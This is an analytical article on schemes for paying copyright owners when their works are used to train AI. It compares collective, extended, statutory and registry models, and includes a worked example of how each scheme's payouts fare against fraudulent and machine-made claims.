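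AI training is closer to photocopying than to broadcasting. Suppose a society licenses a million works for €1 million a year, and its members own 600,000 of them. Under equal treatment each work earns €1, so the society owes €400,000 to non-members it has never dealt with. The right to an individual payment would help a novelist whose books the developer used far more heavily than others. But the novelist would have to prove that heavier use, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish only a general summary of their training content, not a list of works. Without better disclosure, an individual claim would almost always fail.

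Axhamn thinks the model could be a fair and balanced way to clear rights for training, but says it depends on a representative society with good governance and transparent accounts. Music has such societies in most European countries. Bloggers, amateur photographers and forum posters mostly have none, and a contract signed by a society of novelists can't sensibly cover them.

### Extended licences for AI

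Spain was the first EU country to try an extended licence for generative AI. It published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later after strong opposition from authors' organisations, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. One clause required a developer to stop using a work within ten working days after its owner opted out. A developer can't cleanly remove one book's effect from a trained model without retraining it, and the draft didn't explain how the clause would apply to such models.

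EU law leaves room for another attempt, because since 2019 it has let member states create extended licences where asking each owner for permission is "typically onerous and impractical". Collecting societies told the EU Council in 2025 that they preferred this approach for AI. This isn't surprising, since an extended licence would give them many more works to license. But such a licence is valid only in the country that creates it, whereas a developer trains one model for use worldwide.

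An extended licence also fits badly with the EU rule that lets companies mine lawfully accessed works for commercial purposes unless the owner has reserved the right. A national licence can't take that permission away. Developers therefore need a licence only for works whose owners have reserved their rights, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog. Those owners would then fall under the extended licence and would have to refuse a second time to stay out of it. Most authors, who have not reserved their rights, would earn nothing because developers could use their works for free. An extended licence would reach them only if the EU changed the mining rule first.

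The scope of the licence is also a problem. If it covers only the copying involved in training, the developer can still face a claim when the model repeats a passage word for word. If it also covers what the model produces, the collecting society is licensing output that competes with the authors' own books. Developers that already hold direct licences might also pay twice for the same works.

### What a registry entry proves

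Owners in the EU have no standard way to reserve the mining right. Some use robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors should not access, but many AI crawlers ignore it. It can also block search engines, and it does not cover copies of a work elsewhere. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what counts as a valid reservation, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog.

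The European Commission is therefore exploring a central registry of machine-readable reservations. The European Parliament wants the EU Intellectual Property Office, which registers EU trade marks, to manage these reservations. The office's plan to 2030 includes a Copyright Knowledge Centre to help with licensing and dispute resolution, but none of these measures yet provides for payments.

An entry in such a registry would prove that someone declared, on a certain date, that developers may not mine a work. A developer that trained on the work afterwards couldn't easily claim it hadn't known. The entry would not prove that the person who registered the work owns it, or that any developer copied the work. US copyright registration proves more because it carries a legal presumption, though better evidence can overturn it.

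A wrong entry does limited harm while the registry only records refusals. An impostor who reserves the rights in a stranger's novel earns nothing, though the novelist may lose a sale. If the office turned the registry into a hub where developers could also buy licences, as Kluwer Copyright Blog suggests it might, the same false entry would earn the impostor money. The office would then have to check ownership before accepting payments, and probably check the old entries too.

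Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that lets a website publish its terms for AI use in a form that crawlers can read. The RSL Collective, the body behind it, wants to negotiate for many sites at once. A site's operator can use RSL to ask for payment without owning everything on the site. A magazine's site may carry articles whose freelance authors kept their AI rights, and a pirate library could post terms for books it had stolen. PLS is in contact with RSL and with a standards group formed by the BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, Sky News and The Telegraph. That group won't set prices.

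Created by Humans, the marketplace for authors, has to deal with the question of who owns the rights at the moment of sale. A listing proves only that an account holder offered the book. The buyer can require the seller to promise in the contract that they hold the rights, but a promise from someone with a false identity is worthless. Honest authors can also be mistaken about what they own. The Authors Guild says in *AI Licensing* that authors should have the final say on licensing even where the rights might belong to the publisher. That is a bargaining position, and an author who signed the rights away can't regain them by listing the book. A careful marketplace would ask for the contract, or for the publisher's written agreement, before selling anything.

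### Statutory proposals in India, Brazil and Europe

India's proposal goes furthest. In December 2025 an expert committee recommended a mandatory licence for AI training in a working paper published by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and copyright owners could not refuse. A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a share of developers' revenue, and a single non-profit body would collect it and distribute it through the copyright societies for each kind of work. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry association, dissented and asked for a text and data mining exception instead. The working paper has no legal force.

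According to Hollich, an Indian court found that AI training is fair dealing, India's nearest equivalent of fair use, in a case the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI. If that holds, developers owe nothing for training under existing Indian law. Parliament would then have to impose the royalty as a new charge, and copyright owners could no longer present it as a cheaper substitute for lawsuits they expect to win.

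The Brazilian bill creates a duty to pay but no fund. After the Senate's vote, it still needed the lower house's approval to become law. Because the bill sets no price, it helps owners who can bargain. A single songwriter can't bargain with a large AI company, so collecting societies would do most of the negotiating.

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution that describes current law as insufficient for licensing works to generative AI developers (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, 2026). Parliament favours voluntary collective licences for each sector over a statutory fund. It also wants developers to disclose what they train on, and courts to presume infringement when developers don't. The resolution isn't binding. The presumption would matter a great deal to small copyright owners, who can rarely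 prove at present that a developer copied their work.

Some European scholars want statutory payment. One proposal would replace copyright owners' right to refuse data mining with a right to payment, much as several countries charge levies to compensate for private copying. Another would leave licensing to publishers but guarantee authors a share of what publishers negotiate, so that a publisher couldn't sell the training rights and keep all the money.

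A statutory licence would also have to satisfy the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. The test allows exceptions only in certain special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and don't unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. A licence covering nearly every work in existence may not be a special case. But private copying rules also affect huge numbers of works and have survived, so a tightly defined purpose might be enough. Kluwer Copyright Blog argues that one work in a vast dataset earns too little for training alone to conflict with its normal market. Fair payment would reduce the harm to owners, but taking away every author's power to refuse may still be unreasonable.

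| Scheme | Who pays | Owners who do nothing | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK text licence | AI companies that use the store | Stay outside | Over 250 publishers in, buyers sought |
| STIM licence | Songfox first | Stay outside | Pilot |
| GEMA licence | AI music services | Stay outside | On offer at 30% of net income |
| CCC licence | Organisations training on content they already buy | Stay outside | On sale |
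| Spanish extended licence | Developers | Included unless they opt out | Withdrawn in early 2025 |
| Indian mandatory licence | Developers, from revenue | Included, with no right to refuse | Working paper |
| Brazilian bill | Developers, by negotiation | Depends on who bargains for them | Approved by the Senate in 2024 |

### The dispute over consent

Many authors object to compulsory licensing however much it pays. A poet may not want her work used to train a model that writes poems, and a statutory licence replaces her right to refuse with a right to a small payment. The Authors Guild insists that licensing must be each author's choice.

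Supporters of broader schemes reply that consent, in practice, favours creators with lawyers. Small creators often don't know that a licence exists or don't have time to join, and Kluwer Copyright Blog notes that AI threatens them most. Under the EU's text and data mining rule, they can already either opt out or have their work used without payment. A compulsory payment would at least compensate those who don't opt out.

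In ALCS's *Only 7% of authors have given permission for AI to be trained*, 81% of the society's members who responded would support a licence if ALCS could secure one. But 72% would expect to be able to opt out, so the survey doesn't show support for a compulsory licence. The respondents had also already joined a collecting society, which makes them more likely than other writers to trust one. In the British government's online consultation, 88% of responses supported requiring a licence in all cases, while 3% supported the mining exception that ministers then preferred. Because people chose whether to respond, these figures mostly show how strongly creators felt.

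The choice between opt-in and opt-out probably matters more than any survey result. In the ALCS survey, 7% of authors had given permission for AI training, partly because few developers had asked. In the Anthropic settlement, which included books unless their owners removed them, owners removed less than 0.4%. A developer relying on people to opt in might therefore get a small part of the catalogue, while an extended licence could cover nearly all of it with the same authors. Most of the difference would come from people who never made a decision, which favours an extended licence if the aim is to pay as many people as possible but counts against it if silence shouldn't be treated as permission.

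A scheme can reduce this problem by letting non-members opt out easily and leaving their work out of the next model. The opt-out can't remove work from the current model, so an author who learns of the licence a year late has already contributed to a model that stays on the market. Extended licences for training should therefore have short terms, with a long opt-out period before each one.

### What developers say they would be buying

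Developers' main objection is that they don't need permission. The fair use ruling in the Anthropic case supports them, and by Hollich's account the EU court case *Like Company v. Google* and the Indian ruling also favoured them on training. The question isn't settled, because another US court decided against a company that had trained on Thomson Reuters' legal material, and the Munich ruling went against OpenAI. But developers who expect to win in court have little reason to buy a licence.

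They also doubt that anyone could run such a licence. *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, by Stephens, summarises the objections of the American legal scholar Pamela Samuelson. She argues that a licence would have to cover every kind of work, that it would be hard to decide whether owners should be paid once or each time a developer trains, and that administration would be very costly. The Nordic photocopying licence partly answers these objections, since it ran for decades on rough statistics. A contract can settle whether a developer pays once or repeatedly, and a yearly fee linked to revenue avoids counting training runs. The objection about covering every kind of work is harder to answer. West replies that British societies have 40 years' experience of clearing rights, but that experience is with publishers, and much of what models learn from comes from people who have never published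 anything through one.

### Price and cost

Spreading money across everything a model learned from produces very small payments. If a developer with $1 billion of revenue paid 5% of it for 10 million works, each work would earn $5 a year. The Anthropic administrator's estimated costs came to about $25 for each potential owner it wrote to, so at that rate reaching the owner of a single work would use up five years of payments. The small value of each work makes a compulsory licence easier to defend under the treaties, but it also makes the licence hardly worth having for someone with one book. A society that already has its members' bank details could pay them much more cheaply, so statutory money would mostly reach existing members.

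A government that sets the rate also has little price evidence to use. Kluwer Copyright Blog cites a count of more than 79 direct licensing deals between March 2023 and February 2025. But West told Tobitt that many such deals are confidential, and large owners' prices reflect their power to sue, which a rate committee would have to find a way to adjust for. Voluntary licences like CCC's and the CLA's would help if they sold and their prices were published.

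The timing of payment affects competition among developers. The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben warns that charging developers before training imposes the cost at the wrong stage and may hold back innovation. A $2 million upfront fee is trivial for Google but could stop a startup that has no product yet. Payment from revenue, as in the Indian plan, lets the startup train first. But a company can give a model away, or earn from it indirectly through advertising or cloud services, and report little revenue from the model itself. GEMA's minimum royalty guards against this but brings back some of the upfront cost.

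## The schemes compared under the same attacks

However developers pay, some of the money will go to people who are owed nothing. A worked example can show how much by applying the same four attacks to one imaginary fund under each kind of scheme.

The fund holds $100 million for 100,000 honest works. Each work has one owner, and every work earns the same, so without any attack each owner receives $1,000. Running costs are left out at first. The sizes of the attacks are assumptions too:

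- 50,000 invented claimants each claim for a work that doesn't exist.
- Other people wrongly claim the whole payment for 10,000 of the honest works.
- Filers take 33% from the owners of 40,000 works, all of whom would have claimed anyway.
- People generate 200,000 works by machine and enter them under their own names.

So are the rules of the five schemes:

- In the open-claims settlement, the operator pays every completed form and doesn't check whether two forms name the same work.
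- In the closed-list settlement, the list is older than the fund, each listed work earns one payment, and every owner has to file a form.
- The collecting society already has all 100,000 owners as members and pays them without a form. Its identity checks stop 95% of invented claimants.
- The opt-in registry takes an account holder's word and pays whoever lists a work first. A developer buys the whole catalogue for $100 million.
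- The statutory fund follows the mandatory licence in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), the working paper from India's industry department. Owners register works with a self-declaration. Each work carries a standard identifier, such as an ISBN.

| Scheme | 50,000 invented claimants | Wrong claims on 10,000 works | Filers' fees | 200,000 machine-made works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
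| Open claims | $33.3m lost: anyone can file | $9.1m lost: both claimants get paid | $13.2m lost: owners need a form | $66.7m lost: no list keeps them out |
| Closed list | Nothing lost: they have no listed work to claim | $10m held up: rival claims meet on one work | $13.2m lost: owners need a form | Nothing lost: the list is older than the works |
| Collecting society | $2.4m lost: 5% pass the checks | $10m held up: the society freezes disputed works | Nothing lost: members need no form | $66.7m lost: a real member can enter any number |
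| Opt-in registry | $33.3m lost: an account is enough | $10m lost: the first to list gets paid | $13.2m lost: agents list works for a share | $66.7m lost: the developer buys everything |
| Statutory fund | $33.3m lost: a self-declaration is enough | $10m held up: the identifier exposes the rival entry | $13.2m lost: owners must register | $66.7m lost: pay follows the number of works |

A loss of $33.3 million means that each honest owner receives $667 instead of $1,000. A loss of $66.7 million leaves them $333.

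Owners eventually receive money that is held up, but they have to spend time disputing claims. If each dispute takes $350 worth of an owner's time, the 10,000 owners spend $3.5 million worth of time to recover $10 million. Wrong claimants who asked for only a third of each payment, or $333, could collect up to $3.3 million, because few owners would spend $350 worth of time to recover less than that.

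The losses can't be added together, because each attack reduces the money left for the next. The next table applies all four attacks at once.

| Scheme | Honest owners receive | Of which held up in disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | $86.8m | $8.7m |
| Collecting society | $33.1m | $3.3m |
| Statutory fund | $24.8m | $2.5m |
| Open claims | $24.1m | None |
| Opt-in registry | $22.3m | None |

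The closed list is far ahead, but the order of the other four depends heavily on the rule of equal pay. If the society instead paid by sales or plays, and machine-made works earned 3% of the money (the top of the range Deezer reported for AI tracks' share of plays), honest members would receive about $95 million, more than under the closed list. But the society would have to get sales or listening figures from elsewhere, and cheats can fake those.

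The registry's last place also depends on the assumption that the developer buys the whole catalogue. If the developer chose individual works instead, most of the made-up and machine-made ones would probably go unsold. Honest owners would then lose much less, and the developer would pay for the checking.

### How the Indian proposal would handle the same attacks

DPIIT expects fake and duplicate claims, and asks the societies that distribute the money to filter them with watermarks, blockchain records and content fingerprints. These tools are better at detecting copies than newly fabricated works. A fingerprint matches a file to a known work, so it does not flag a newly generated story. A blockchain record shows when someone made an entry, but not who wrote the work. A watermark reveals AI output only if the generator added one and nobody removed it.

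The registration form may also ask when the owner created or published the work, so that works newer than a model earn nothing from it. This is the closest the proposal comes to a closed list. If their makers gave honest dates, this year's machine-made works would earn nothing from last year's model, but they could qualify when the developer trained its next model.

Under the paper's scheme, each society chooses how to divide the money, and one of the paper's example methods would limit the damage. It scores works on website traffic, licensing, citations, awards and social media attention, then gives 60% of the money to high-value works, 30% to medium-value works and 10% to low-value works. Suppose the 100,000 honest works split into 10,000 high, 30,000 medium and 60,000 low, and all the machine-made works land in the low group.

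| Group | Payment per work before | Payment per work after 200,000 machine-made works |
|---|---|---|
| High | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Medium | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Low | $167 | $38 |

Honest owners lose $7.7 million instead of $66.7 million, but the owners who were earning least bear the whole loss. The scores also create a new way to cheat, because website traffic makes up 40% of the score and bots can generate it. A work that moves from the low group to the high one earns about $6,000 instead of $38.

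### Costs outside the table

The table starts with 100,000 honest works and leaves out all others. A closed list drawn from old records may miss most of the works a developer used, and an opt-in registry may miss even more. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), an analysis for the European Parliament, cites a study of LAION, a huge dataset of web images, in which about seven in 10,000 rightsholders had actively allowed the use of their work. At that rate, 70 of the 100,000 owners would join. The real figure would be higher, because nobody was paying the owners in that study, but a $100 million fund would probably still miss many of the people it was meant for.

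The Indian proposal covers every lawfully accessed work but pays only for registered ones, so owners who never hear of it would have their works used without payment. If a field has no society or similar body, the central collective would hold its money for three years while it formed one. After that, the money would go to a welfare fund for the field, which could pay for studios, equipment or training.

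Running costs differ less than fraud losses. At the Anthropic administrator's estimate of $25 per potential owner, administration would cost $2.5 million for 100,000 owners. Lawyers' fees at the same 6.8% would add $6.8 million, for a one-time total of $9.3 million. A collecting society has costs every year. Peukert found that overheads averaged 10.1% at 19 European societies, which would be $10.1 million on this fund. The 19 are mostly large western European societies out of 163 on his list, so smaller ones may spend a larger share on overheads. In India, both the central collective and the societies below it would have costs to cover.

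The closed list was slow in practice. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement expected to send the first payments in the week of 23 November 2026, about 13 months after the judge's written preliminary approval. On 23 October 2026, seven weeks after the claim notices went out, the two sides were still asking the judge to approve more instructions for the website. According to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026), claimants kept asking how co-owners would share payments and how to use the portal. A statutory fund may take longer, since DPIIT says setting rates for broadcasting in India takes years. DPIIT proposes a committee with a deadline, but developers and owners could challenge its rates in court. At 5% interest, each year's delay in paying out a $100 million fund costs the owners about $5 million, unless the fund earns interest for them.

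The schemes also differ in what owners can do about a bad operator. Owners can move their works from one registry to another, and in a settlement a judge supervises the administrator. Under the Indian plan, they would have no alternative to the central collective and its member societies. Each society's general body would approve the rules for dividing the money, so owners who registered without joining would presumably have no vote. They could complain to a grievance cell and then go to court, which is a lot of trouble for a small royalty. The Deccan Herald opinion piece *AI and copyright one licence many problems* also objects to the centralisation, but it favours letting developers mine public data unless owners opt out, which would pay most creators nothing.

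### What official comparisons measure

Peukert compares schemes by their value to society as a whole, not by how much reaches honest creators. His model adds up the benefits to users, AI companies and creators, then subtracts the cost of running the scheme and making new works. A statutory licence comes first, at $98.8 billion a year, because developers can use every work and the royalty is low. A voluntary licensing market with equal bargaining power comes second, at $84.6 billion, and copyright exceptions without payment do worse.

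Creators do much worse under the statutory licence, the winning scheme. In the licensing market they gain about $32.2 billion a year after costs. Under the statutory licence they receive about $2.2 billion, but almost all of it covers the cost of making the extra works, leaving them $3 million. The scheme still wins in the model because it pays creators only enough to keep producing. The model bases production costs on an estimate of $1.64 per song, and an author who spent two years on a book would need more than that to carry on. Peukert stresses that the figures illustrate the model and are not policy advice.

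His model has no term for false claims. The money that reaches creators is

(1 − *τ*) × *r* × *S*,

where *r* is the royalty rate, *S* is AI companies' sales and *τ* is the share that goes on overheads, which he sets at 10%. If a share *φ* of the remaining money goes to false or machine-made entries, honest creators receive

(1 − *τ*) × (1 − *φ*) × *r* × *S*.

If 200,000 of 300,000 works are machine-made, *φ* is two thirds, and honest creators receive 30 cents of each dollar of royalties. Paying them $2.2 billion would then take $6.6 billion after overheads are deducted.

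Even so, the statutory licence might remain first. In this kind of accounting, money that a cheat collects still counts as income, so theft transfers more welfare than it destroys. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which scheme protects creators, and the table above is little help in judging which is best for society.

Neither side of the industry is likely to support the statutory licence, according to Complete Music Update's *EU report says statutory licensing is the best way to balance copyright* (2025). DPIIT also ranked a mandatory licence above voluntary, collective and extended collective licences and exceptions. It judged the options mainly on developers' access to works, the cost of negotiating, and fair pay. It treated fraud as a problem for the societies to solve over "a few years".

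The UK government has not published a ranking of these schemes. Its impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers four options for copyright law, including leaving it unchanged. It doesn't compare ways of dividing payments or put a monetary value on costs or benefits.

### Combined designs

Since no single scheme stops all four attacks, a designer would combine their rules. The figures below again rest on assumptions.

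**A closed list with automatic payment.** Suppose the records show a verified, undisputed owner for 80,000 works, and the operator pays those owners without requiring a form. Only the other 20,000 owners have to file. If 40% of them use filers, the fees fall from $13.2 million to $2.6 million. If wrong claims fall on a tenth of those 20,000 works, only $2 million is held up. But where the records are out of date, the operator pays the wrong person even though nobody filed a claim. If that happens with 2% of the automatic payments, honest owners lose $1.6 million. The operator can catch some of these mistakes by naming the intended payee to every known co-owner and allowing a few weeks for objections. People can still file wrong claims, and the scheme still leaves out works that aren't on the list.

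**A registry that pays only after cross-checks.** Before paying, the operator looks up each work in a source the seller can't edit, such as a national library's catalogue, and writes to the owner or publisher named there. If this stops 98% of invented claimants, the remaining 1,000 take about $1 million instead of $33.3 million. Wrong claims on works whose owner is alive and reachable become disputes, so the $10 million is delayed instead of lost.

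The honest creators who lose money are likely to be photographers and bloggers, whose works appear in no catalogue. If a tenth of the works have no outside record, their owners can't collect the $10 million they are due without other proof.

A self-published machine-made book can have a genuine ISBN and a genuine owner, so it still passes every check, and 200,000 such books would still cut the payment to about $333. The operator could ask for evidence that the developer trained on each work, but owners rarely have any, so developers would have to provide it. In a survey of artists cited by the UK government, 22% had identified a use of their work in AI training and 63% were unsure.

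**A free official helper with a fee cap** can be added to any of the five schemes, but it does nothing about false claims or machine-made works. If half of the filers' 40,000 clients use the helper instead, and a 10% cap applies to the rest, fees fall from $13.2 million to $2 million. The helper would cost $300,000 at half an hour per person and $30 an hour. Filers may charge for "advice" outside the cap, and may drop heirs whose rights are hard to trace unless the cap allows more for that work.

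Suppose 20 people registered the 200,000 machine-made works with a collecting society, 10,000 each. If the society pays for no more than 100 works per member, only 2,000 of them count, and honest owners lose about $2 million instead of $66.7 million.

The cheats would then borrow names. If 2,000 friends, relatives and strangers registered 100 works each, all 200,000 works would qualify again. Each name would bring in about $33,000, which leaves plenty to pay the person who lent it. With a limit of five works, a name would be worth at most $5,000, and the cheats would need 40,000 names to register all their works. That limit would not hurt honest owners in this example, where each has one work, but it would badly hurt a photographer with 5,000 pictures. A society could pay for more works if a member can show sales or publication from before the scheme began. This would combine a closed list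 for established creators with a limit for newcomers.
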